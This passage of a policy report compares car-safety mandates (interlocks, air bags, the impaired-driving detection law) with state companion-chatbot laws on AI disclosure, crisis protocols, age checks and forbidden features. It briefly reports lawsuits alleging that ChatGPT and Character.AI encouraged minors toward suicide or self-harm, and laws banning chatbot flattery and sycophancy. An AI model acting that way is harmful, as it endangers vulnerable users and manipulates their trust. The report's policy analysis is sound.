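NHTSA chose 25 mph but called the decision interim and promised to collect more data. O'Neill believed that the agency was split and that the deputy transportation secretary, Mortimer Downey, had made the choice.

### Why the requirement survived

After air bags killed nearly 200 children, Congress required better ones. By contrast, it had abolished the ignition interlock, which annoyed millions of drivers, within about a year of its introduction.

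Most people supported air bags even when the news about them was worst. In June 1996, 51 percent of people in a national survey knew of problems with air bags, and 67 percent still wanted them in their next car. In January 1997, 73 percent of drivers with air bags told IIHS they did not want them disconnected. By contrast, 59 percent of drivers had disliked the interlock.

Every driver had to comply with the interlock each time they started the car, whereas an air bag requires nothing of most people and stays out of sight unless they crash. Air bags did far worse harm, but to a small number of families, and other parents could avoid most of the risk by putting children in the back seat. Many people had also read about drivers who walked away from wrecks in cars with air bags, but few could have named someone the interlock had saved.

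When the air bag's faults became public, carmakers, insurers and safety groups paid for a campaign, run jointly with the government, to make it safer and keep the public's trust in it. None of them had defended the interlock in 1974. By the time of the campaign, carmakers had built air bags into nearly every new car and were using them to compete for buyers, so they would have gained little from repeal of the requirement.

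NHTSA also handled the complaints differently. It had dismissed the carmakers' fears about the interlock as speculative, but in 1997 it argued that the continued use of any safety device depended on public acceptance. It gave that as a reason for both the weaker bags and the switches, even though it thought each might lead to more deaths. The polls suggest that most people would have kept their air bags anyway. Still, owners who were afraid of the bag had a lawful way to turn it off, and few used it.

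## The 2021 law on detecting impaired drivers

In November 2021, 47 years after ending the belt interlock requirement, Congress ordered another device that could keep a car from moving. In Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, it told NHTSA to require equipment in new passenger vehicles that detects a drunk or otherwise impaired driver and then prevents or limits the car's operation.

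In 2023, 12,429 people died in crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more, the legal limit in every state but Utah. That was about 30 percent of all road deaths, according to NHTSA's report to Congress on the law, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). IIHS (2024) told the agency that the share has not changed in nearly three decades. In June, Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026), which campaigned for the law, repeated an IIHS estimate that it will save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully in place. That is more than four-fifths of the 12,429 deaths, so the sensors would have to miss very few drunk drivers.

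The equipment must work "passively", which NHTSA interprets much as it did in Standard 208. This excludes the interlocks that courts order for convicted drunk drivers, who must blow into a tube before the engine will start. MADD's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Fact Sheet* (2023) emphasizes this difference. The new device could still prevent someone from driving, but a sober driver would never notice it as long as it worked. If Brock Adams was right that drivers hated the belt interlock because it forced them to do something, sober drivers should tolerate this device, provided it seldom mistakes them for drunk ones.

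The law required NHTSA to issue the rule by November 15, 2024 if the rule would satisfy the 1966 Act. Otherwise the agency could take up to three more years, but had to report to Congress each year on the reasons for the delay.

### Breath, touch and cameras

Section 24220 allows a system that measures the driver's blood alcohol, one that infers impairment from how the driver behaves, or a combination. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), the notice that opened the rulemaking, describes what each would involve. NHTSA let carmakers choose between air bags and automatic belts, but under this law it may pick one option itself.

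NHTSA and a carmakers' coalition have been developing alcohol sensors since 2008. One samples the breath the driver naturally exhales on getting into the car. The other sits in the start button or the steering wheel, shines light into the skin and calculates the alcohol level from the wavelengths that come back. In 2024 the agency expected finished designs for passive versions of both by 2025. As of February 2026, no production car had either. Several states were trying out a breath sensor in their own vehicles, but the driver had to blow towards it, so it would not have met the law.

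Cameras are further along, since many cars with driver assistance already use them to monitor the driver's eyes and face. Most of these systems are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness. Drunkenness produces many of the same signs, but the difference matters because a tired driver can recover with a rest, while a drunk one may need hours. Sunglasses or a hat can hide the face, and automatic lane-keeping hides the weaving that might have shown that a driver was drunk.

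A combined system could make up for some of these weaknesses. NHTSA suggested that a sensor might detect a trace of alcohol and activate the camera, which would have to confirm that the driver was impaired, since the trace might come from hand sanitiser. It also suggested starting with a blood alcohol limit of 0.15, where sensors would make fewer mistakes. Nearly two-thirds of deaths in drunk-driving crashes involve a level that high.

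For testing such a system, NHTSA also lacks an adequate stand-in for a drunk driver, much as it lacked an adequate crash dummy in 1972. It has built a prototype that imitates a drunk driver's breath, but no production car has a sensor to test it on. Camera systems would need a different stand-in, which the agency has not yet developed.

### What "prevent or limit" could mean

The simplest way to stop a drunk person from driving is to lock the ignition or gearshift before the trip starts. IIHS prefers this to intervening later, and NHTSA thinks it would address the largest number of deaths.

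The options are worse once the car is moving. The car could switch to a "limp home" mode, driving slowly and keeping a long gap to the vehicle ahead. It could stop in its lane with the hazard lights on, as some cars with driver assistance already do when the driver stops responding, but other cars might then hit it. Pulling over to the shoulder is safer but requires a car that can change lanes by itself. A warning alone would probably not satisfy the law, because the driver could keep driving.

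Locking the car can put someone in danger even when the system correctly detects an impaired driver. In 2024 NHTSA asked the public about a drunk person who is stranded late at night or walks home along the road, and about a camper who has been drinking and has to escape a wildfire. An emergency override would help the camper, but drunk drivers could use it routinely unless the rule limited it, perhaps with a low top speed. A sober passenger could also press the touch sensor for the driver. And federal law does not stop owners from disabling the equipment themselves, as many did with the 1974 interlock.

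### How many stops would be wrong

NHTSA's 2026 report gives a figure of 227 billion car trips a year and cites a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. By these figures, about one trip in 1,800 (0.056 percent) would involve a drunk driver.

Suppose a system is 99.9 percent accurate, meaning that it wrongly stops one sober driver in 1,000 and wrongly passes one drunk driver in 1,000. It would stop about 227 million of the 226.9 billion sober trips, or some 620,000 a day. It would also stop nearly all of the 127 million drunk trips, so about 64 percent of its roughly 354 million stops would be wrong.

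The answer depends heavily on how common drunk driving is. The CDC figure is probably too low because it relies on people's own accounts. *The Ultimate Solution to Impaired Driving Is Within Reach* (Streetsblog USA, 2023) reports that 1.5 percent of drivers in NHTSA's last roadside survey, in 2013–14, were over the limit. That figure is too high for all trips because it comes from weekend nights.

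| Accuracy | Drunk trips a year | Sober trips stopped | Drunk trips stopped | Share of stops that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 127 million (0.056%) | 227 million | 127 million | 64% |
| 99.9% | 3.4 billion (1.5%) | 224 million | 3.4 billion | 6% |
| 99.99% | 127 million (0.056%) | 23 million | 127 million | 15% |
| 99.99% | 3.4 billion (1.5%) | 22 million | 3.4 billion | 0.7% |

The share of stops that are wrong depends heavily on the rate of drunk driving, but the number of sober people stopped barely changes with it, because nearly all trips are sober either way. The same arithmetic applies to any check for a small group in a large population, including the age checks in some chatbot laws.

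NHTSA wrote that 99.9 percent accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year. Applying that error rate to the agency's own trip count gives 227 million, well above that range. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column hostile to the device, repeated the agency's "millions" and so understated the case against it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told NHTSA that even 99.99 percent accuracy would not be good enough. The agency knows of no technology claimed to come anywhere near 99.9 percent. At 99 percent, the CDC's figure for drunk driving implies that about 19 in 20 stops would be wrong.

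A single accuracy figure can also mislead. A device that never stopped anybody would be right on 99.94 percent of trips, because drivers are sober on that share of them. A useful rule would need separate limits on how many sober drivers the device stops and how many drunk drivers it misses. Designers can usually reduce one error only by increasing the other. Starting with a threshold of 0.15, for example, would stop fewer sober drivers but miss more drunk ones.

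At 99.9 percent accuracy, someone who makes 1,000 trips a year, a little under three a day, could expect to be wrongly stopped once a year. If the errors were random, 63 percent of such drivers would have at least one a year. The comparable figure for the 1974 belt interlock was 9 percent. Real errors would probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as someone with an eye condition that looks like drunkenness on camera.

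The device could still do more good than harm. NHTSA values preventing a death at about $14.1 million. If the technology saved 10,000 lives a year and wrongly stopped 227 million trips, its benefits would outweigh the wrong stops as long as each cost the driver less than about $620 on average, leaving aside the price of the equipment. A wrong stop that a second test clears up in a minute costs far less than that. But drivers might still get rid of the device, as they did the belt interlock, which also saved lives.

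### The "kill switch" campaign

Opponents call the device a "kill switch", and some claim the government will control it. The Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) describes a switch that lets the government disable cars remotely. Motor1's *Mechanic Says New 'Kill Switch' Will Allow Government Access To Your Car* reports a mechanic's claim that government access will start in 2027.

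These claims are false. Section 24220 calls for a system in the car that responds to the car's own driver, and its definition gives officials no way to send the car a command. New cars will not have to carry the equipment in 2027 either, because there is no rule, and NHTSA estimated in 2024 that carmakers would need at least 18 to 24 months to build finished sensors into their models. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both corrected the claims in July 2026.

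The name is partly fair, though, since the law does require equipment that can stop people from using their own cars. Some of the objections to that are serious. A camera that watches the driver's face could also record it, and the definition in section 24220 doesn't limit what a carmaker may keep. Tennant (2026) asks whether police could get the data without a warrant and whether hackers could shut off a car. NHTSA had asked for comments on privacy and hacking two years earlier, and said it would work out the privacy risks when it proposed a rule.

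Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky, the law's most persistent opponent in Congress, asks how drivers will appeal a "roadside conviction" if their car shuts down. Being unable to start a car is not a conviction and carries no penalty, but drivers do need a quick way to contest a mistake. A second test is the obvious remedy, and NHTSA has not decided whether or when to allow one.

The public seemed to favour the law before becoming familiar with the technology. In a survey by Johns Hopkins researchers, which NHTSA cites, 63 percent of respondents supported the law and 65 percent agreed that all new cars should have a sensor that stops drunk drivers. People answering such questions are probably thinking of other people's drunk driving. By contrast, the 1974 surveys that found the interlock unpopular questioned drivers who had used it.

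### No rule, and votes to stop one

By late October 2026 NHTSA had not proposed a rule. It had asked questions in January 2024, received more than 3,000 comments and missed the November 2024 deadline. In February 2026 it told Congress that its findings had not changed materially since its December 2024 report. The law requires these reports to include an expected timetable, but the timetable section contains no dates.

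IIHS argued in 2024 that a requirement would get the sensors finished, and noted that NHTSA may require technology that is not yet ready, as the Sixth Circuit held in 1972. But a standard must also be practicable, and NHTSA can fairly say that nothing it has tested is accurate enough. It is less clear why NHTSA could not propose accuracy limits with a long lead time, like the one Adams gave for air bags in 1977, and let the makers respond.

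The agency is late with many other rules too. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) summarises a report by the Congressional Research Service. Of 22 rules that Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, NHTSA had finished six by 2022, all of them late. In a broader count from December 2024, covering transport laws of 2012, 2015 and 2021, it had finished 38 of 57. Its staff fell 30 percent, from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. The agency's general backlog could therefore explain the missed deadline without any opposition to the "kill switch".

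Opponents have tried to block funding for the mandate. In November 2023 the House rejected Massie's defunding amendment 229 to 201, with only two Democrats voting for it, as The Federalist's *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve Kill Switch Mandate* (2023) reports. He tried again on January 22, 2026 and lost 268 to 164, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026).

The rule's opponents did better in committee. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to deny funds for the rule (Breitbart News, *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision to End Biden-Era Auto ‘Kill Switch’*). Under the amendment, the Transportation Secretary "may study" the technology instead. The committee then approved the spending bill 34 to 27 (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’*, 2026). MADD blamed years of inaccurate claims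 about the law.

Other Republicans want to repeal section 24220 outright. Representatives Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, and Burlison (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*, each drafted a one-sentence repeal. McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch,'* reports that Representative Scott Perry is promoting a No Kill Switches in Cars Act, citing privacy and cost. The next chance to repeal the section may be the long-term transport bill, which the new Congress will take up in 2027, according to Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*. Democrats will control the House by then, which makes repeal less likely.

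### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking requires no action from the driver. Sensors detect a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, and the car brakes if the driver does not react in time. In 2024 NHTSA issued Standard No. 127, which makes the system compulsory from September 2029. It must work at up to 90 miles per hour and avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests at rising speeds.

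On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline to September 2031, and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites the trouble that 2025 model-year cars still had avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected".

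Almost all new cars and light trucks already have some form of automatic braking, so the delay to the braking rule only postpones better systems, whereas a delay to the impaired-driving rule leaves drivers without a system to detect impairment.

Automatic braking makes mistakes too, and NHTSA has asked for data on cars that brake for no reason. Such an error can be more dangerous than a car wrongly failing to start, because the car behind may not stop in time. But it lasts only a moment, and the driver can still complete the trip. In May 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a bill that would extend automatic braking's protection to cyclists and motorcyclists, which Consumer Reports (2026) welcomed. About two weeks later, another House committee voted to defund the impaired-driving rule.

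## Chatbot laws: reminders, crisis responses and age checks

While NHTSA's rule on impaired drivers stalled, states moved quickly to regulate companion chatbots, which are AI systems that people use for ongoing personal conversation. Twelve states had passed such laws by September 2026, and many of the laws define companion chatbots broadly enough to cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

### Deaths, lawsuits and the companies' own changes

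Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him, according to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026). California named its second chatbot law after him. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the sponsors' press release, states as fact that ChatGPT coached him, which his parents have to prove in their lawsuit.

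Other families had sued Character.AI, an app on which users design characters and talk to them. Google and Character.AI settled suits in January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports. That month Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state accused Character.AI of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the complaint alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave instructions to children considering suicide. Eight states sued OpenAI together in October.

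The companies had already begun to change their products. Meta and Character.AI barred minors from their chatbots. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, and in January 2026 it began to guess from people's behaviour which users were under 18 and to give them a stricter version. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie. Companies can withdraw voluntary safeguards, though, as General Motors did with its air cushion in 1976.

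### Reminders

New York's first chatbot law passed with the 2025 state budget and took effect that November. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires the operator, meaning the chatbot's provider, to tell users that they are "not communicating with a human". The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though this is required no more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. The law covers users of every age. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

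California's first law, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must tell adults that a chatbot is AI only if it would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. They must always tell users they know to be minors, and every three hours must also send them a message that "reminds the user to take a break". Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

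Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member, made the best case for the notice in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He argued that people know they are talking to an AI but start to react as if it were a person, and that the notice interrupts that process. This assumes that a familiar fact still has some effect the second or tenth time someone reads it. California's break reminder appears only after three hours, so a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two hours and fifty minutes every evening would never see it.

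TikTok tested a similar measure, a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, who could carry on by entering a passcode. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107 in the company's own test, according to internal documents that came to light in 2024 through Kentucky's lawsuit against it. The effect was about as slight as that of the belt buzzer in 1972 cars. This result gives little reason to expect much from a message that users can dismiss, although watching videos is not the same as confiding in a chatbot, and an average can hide a larger effect on a few heavy users.

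A reminder could also harm someone in crisis who talks to a chatbot because they have nobody else. Neither statute lets an operator withhold the reminder during a crisis.

The notice that a chatbot is not human most resembles the dashboard light for an unfastened seat belt, which informs the driver without requiring any action. The break reminder is closer to the seat belt buzzer, which, after the interlock's repeal, NHTSA limited to eight seconds.

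SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, repeals California's three-hour reminder requirement from January 1, 2027. The new law's rules for minors, which include periodic notices and "usage reminders" at no fixed interval, do not start until July 1. Based on the text of the two statutes, California will therefore require no break reminders for six months.

### Crisis responses

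All twelve laws require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. In New York, the protocol must refer users to a service such as the 988 crisis line when the system detects such expressions, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1701*. In California, a chatbot may not engage with anyone "unless the operator maintains a protocol" that prevents suicidal content and refers users at risk to a hotline or text line. The operator must also publish the protocol's details.

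From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The count will show how often the safeguard was triggered, but not whether anybody called the hotline or was helped by it. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the law does not define those methods.

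These protocols will run very often. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users, it would add 800,000 false positives, or 40 percent of all its alerts, because those users far outnumber the people at risk. An accurate alcohol sensor would stop many sober drivers for the same reason.

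The harm from a mistaken alert depends on what the alert triggers. Someone who is shown a crisis line number they don't need loses a few seconds. SB 1119 requires more when an operator concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm. The operator must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. It may not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child that it is notifying the parent. Notifying a parent by mistake could do a good deal of damage to trust between a teenager and their family.

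The crisis protocol most resembles the air bag, which covers everyone, stays inactive in normal use and depends on a sensor to detect an emergency.

### California: check ages or protect everyone

SB 243 protected a minor only if the operator knew the user was one, so an operator that did not ask had little to do. SB 1119, or Adam's Law, removes that advantage. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators must either determine each user's age or apply the protections for minors to all users.

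Those protections include settings that only a parent can change:

- the chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation into the next
- it sends no push notifications
- a single session lasts at most one hour
- total use across the operator's chatbots is at most two hours a day

If no parent's account is linked to the child's, the settings stay as they are. A parent can also shut off access altogether for a child under 16. The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17, who may store old conversations and continue them later.

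The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from doing any of fourteen things with a child. These include expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, encouraging "reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support" and giving "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032.

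Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress.

An operator that bars children avoids nearly all of these requirements and only has to check ages and publish how it does so. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because he did not want children shut out. According to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the bill would have kept a companion chatbot from children if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. In his veto message, in the California State Assembly's *AB 1064*, Newsom wrote that the state could not prepare young people for AI by keeping them from it. SB 1119 allows companies to serve children, but a company may exclude them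 rather than face the audits and lawsuits, especially if it has already barred minors.

### New York: a list of forbidden features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), on October 28, 2026. It makes it unlawful to provide "unsafe AI companion features" to a user unless the operator has determined, by an approved method, that the user is not a minor. A user whose age the operator has not checked therefore gets the same version as a child.

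The twelve listed features include some that hardly anyone defends, such as outputs that promote suicide, describe sexually explicit conduct or encourage secrecy. Others are common in chatbots. The chatbot may not suggest that it has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user. It may not present outputs as its own opinions, ask unprompted about the user's feelings, or engage in "flattery or sycophancy". It may not use information about a user's health, well-being or personal life that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session.

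The law covers any generative AI system that answers in natural language and adapts to the user as the conversation continues. It exempts tools for customer service, research and technical help, but only if they cannot respond on other subjects, so a general assistant is not exempt. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it.

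New York's law has no equivalent of California's "reasonable measures". A feature is unsafe if it produces a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, has asked whether a single unexpected reply would be enough to make a feature unsafe. This matters a lot to chatbot makers, who cannot predict every sentence their systems will produce.

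The list most resembles the crash test that the Sixth Circuit rejected in 1972, because it requires a result without specifying an instrument that would give every laboratory the same reading. Two reasonable people can disagree about whether a reply to a child is flattery.

### What an adult has to do

Under both laws, an adult has to establish their age to be sure of getting the full product, but the two states differ in what evidence they accept.

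| | California, SB 1119 | New York, S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| In an app | The phone's operating system reports an age bracket of 18 or over | A method allowed under the state's social media law, or a "reasonable" one until those rules exist |
| In a web browser | Under draft rules, a face estimate, an identity document or a cryptographic proof of age | The same as in an app |
| Typing in an age | Not enough in a browser | Counts only if the user claims to be a minor |
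| Choice of method | Depends on the operator | At least two, one of which avoids government documents or keeps the user anonymous to the operator |
| When the limits on minors start | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a separate California statute that requires operating systems to collect a user's age at account setup and pass an age bracket to each app. A chatbot operator that cannot get this signal must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's draft rules for that law reject a user's own declaration of age.

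An adult with a phone may have nothing further to do, while an adult in a browser has to show their face or a document. The phone's age signal is only as accurate as the age someone entered during setup. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 would pass, but an honest adult on a library computer would have to prove their age.

If an operator instead applies the protections to everyone, an adult can have the memory, notification and time limits lifted only once the operator has "actual knowledge" that they are not a child. The limits on romance and flattery would remain. A company with paying adult customers is unlikely to choose this option.

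California's phone signal is closest to the automatic belt, which required occupants only to close the door. The age check in a browser is closest to the ignition interlock, except that a user who fails the check still gets a chatbot. The time and memory limits that a parent can change are like a switchable passenger air bag, which stays on unless someone makes a case for turning it off.

### Errors, evasion and annoyance

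Software can estimate age from a photograph, but not precisely. In 2024 the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs. On visa photographs, the best had an average error of 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in 2014. An error of that size doesn't matter for a 40-year-old, but the software will often classify a 19-year-old as a minor and sometimes a 16-year-old as an adult. An operator can catch more children by raising the cut-off to 21 or 25, but must then ask more young adults for other proof of age.

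Suppose that a tenth of a chatbot's users are minors and that an age check correctly classifies 95 percent of each group. About a third of the users it treats as minors would be adults. Detecting drunk drivers is much harder, because they are far rarer on the road than minors are on a chatbot. An adult can also correct the mistake once and have the result saved to their account, whereas a sensor would test a sober driver on every trip. New York requires operators to delete the information they collect for the check, but they can presumably keep the result.

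People evade age checks. When Britain began to enforce them for pornography and some other content in July 2025, Proton, which sells software that hides a user's location, reported that hourly sign-ups rose more than 1,400 percent above their normal level. That figure covers one company and doesn't show what share of people evaded the checks. Some car owners similarly evaded a safety feature in 1974 by unplugging the seat sensor. S9051B applies only to people physically in New York, so a user who appears to be in New Jersey may never see a check.

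Users also object when a chatbot becomes stricter after they have formed a relationship with it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many people found warm, with GPT-5, and after loud protests it restored the older model for paying customers within days. The following month it began passing some emotional conversations to a more cautious model, and some users complained that it was treating adults like children. The complaints came from the most attached users, much as the angry letters about the interlock did, so they are weak evidence of what most people think. But the companion laws are about these same attached users.

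### How the twelve laws differ

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws as they stood on September 1. All of them require a notice that the user is talking to an AI and a crisis protocol. All but New York's and Rhode Island's also imposed duties towards minors, and New York added such duties eight weeks later.

| State | In effect | What sets the law apart |
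|---|---|---|
| New York | 2025; second law from January 2027 | Began with notices and crisis referrals for all ages; now also lists forbidden features |
| California | January 2026; most of SB 1119 from July 2027 | Requires age checks or protection for all, then audits |
| Hawaii | 2026 | No exception for business chatbots |
| Colorado | 2027 | Requires reasonable age estimation; restricts chatbots from posing as doctors, dietitians or lawyers |
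| Connecticut | 2027 | Forbids offering minors a chatbot that is foreseeably capable of listed harms |
| Georgia | 2027 | Requires age estimation where it is proportionate to the risk of sexual content |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation |
| Oregon | 2027 | Requires clinical expertise in deciding what to do if a user stays in crisis |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | No special duties towards minors |
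| Washington | 2027 | Chatbots may not claim to be human to anyone |

Colorado and Connecticut define chatbots as broadly as Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska do. The other states' laws mostly cover only chatbots that seem human and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. In most states, an operator's duties towards minors begin when it knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor.

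Connecticut's rule is much the same as the one Newsom vetoed. Compliance depends on what a chatbot is capable of, and a company can hardly promise that a general-purpose model is incapable of a particular behavior. The safest way to comply may be to bar minors from using the chatbot.

Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in August. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods of estimating age to satisfy both Colorado and California, which would spare companies from building a separate check for each state.

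### The objections

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes age checks for all users because they force companies to collect more personal information. She proposes instead a flag that parents could set on a child's device. Apps that serve age-restricted material would have to check for the flag, and adult users would not have to do anything or hand over any information.

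Age checks create a privacy risk. Discord, a chat service, said in October 2025 that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a supplier that handled appeals about age. New York's rules on deletion and on a method without government documents reduce this risk but do not protect users if a supplier breaks them. The flag works only if a parent sets it, which makes it an active restraint like a manual seat belt, and many people leave those unfastened. California's phone signal is similar but collects an age from everyone, so it is the better design if people answer honestly.

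A law that restricts what a chatbot can say also restricts what its users, including adults, can hear. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes the argument that users have their own right to receive information. The Supreme Court relied on the First Amendment in 2011 when it struck down a California law on violent video games for minors. In reply, the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* argues that if a government may restrict a product in the physical world, it may restrict the digital counterpart. That argument supports restrictions on sexual material, which the law has long kept from children, but it gives much less support to a ban on a chatbot's opinions, because shops have no comparable duty to check a customer's age before offering an opinion.

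The most troubling objection is that the rules may take help away from children. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts in it. New York's memory rule may bar the chatbot from using the earlier remark to warn the child. California avoided this problem by excluding information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its limits on memory. New York's S9051B has no such exception, though the attorney general could try to deal with the case through regulations under the law.

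Another of the forum's examples is "I'm proud of you for telling me that." If a chatbot said this to a child who had just disclosed something painful, it could count as encouragement or as forbidden flattery. California's time limits raise a similar problem, because the statute makes no exception for a child who is in distress when the hour ends. The crisis protocol would still apply, and the law allows the chatbot to give children suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

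Supporters can answer that Adam Raine's parents and other families allege that long, trusting conversations were dangerous in themselves. According to the New York State Senate, Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed S9051 with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, using research on how companion chatbots affect young people. A chatbot that never forgets and always approves could comfort one child and harm another, so a single rule will be wrong for some children.

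Businesses raised narrower complaints. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an early draft would cover tutoring, language learning and accessibility tools. The final exemptions partly address this objection, but they don't cover a tutor that can also talk about a pupil's day. The California State Assembly's *SB 1119* reports that one trade group complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243 and another that it would cost startups too much. But no business opposition here closely matched the carmakers' hostility to Standard 208. CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the March draft unless the legislature amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction". The final bill passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly.

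The sharpest criticism of New York's law was that it is vague. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, called the law deeply flawed and said it could force companies to restrict homework help. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), asked where ordinary responsiveness ends and forbidden behaviour begins. In the same report, Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called it the strongest such law in the country, which could be true even if it is vague.

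### The court cases

In early November 2026, a suit against S9051B was possible but had not been filed. Most court rulings on the same kinds of duties have concerned social media laws, in cases brought by NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and TikTok. Those rulings are the best guide to what will happen to the chatbot laws.

Reminders, the mildest safeguard in cars, look surprisingly vulnerable to legal challenge when required online. Beecher Local's *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a federal judge blocked a Colorado law requiring social media platforms to show minors regular pop-up notices. On November 13, 2026, NetChoice sued New York over mental health warnings on social media. According to Foster's *NetChoice Sues New York* (2026), the group argues that the state may not force websites to speak for it. Law360's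 *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that the complaint relies on the Colorado ruling.

A notice that a chatbot is not human should be easier to defend, since nobody disputes that fact and courts give governments more room to require plain facts than contested claims. Telling a child to take a break is advice, which makes it more like the Colorado notices.

A preliminary ruling against a Virginia law is a discouraging precedent for California's time limits. The Virginia law set a default limit of one hour a day on social media for users under 16. A federal judge blocked its enforcement on February 27, 2026, less than two months after it took effect (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). California's SB 1119 sets looser limits of two hours a day but also covers 16- and 17-year-olds.

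Courts disagree on age checks. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in Nebraska blocked age verification and parental consent for social media but left in place a dashboard for parents. That suggests SB 1119's parental controls may be more likely to survive a legal challenge than its age checks. The same month, the Sixth Circuit upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media, a decision that Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, call a victory of moral panic over the First Amendment. They trace the trend to the Supreme Court's 2025 decision allowing age checks on pornography sites.

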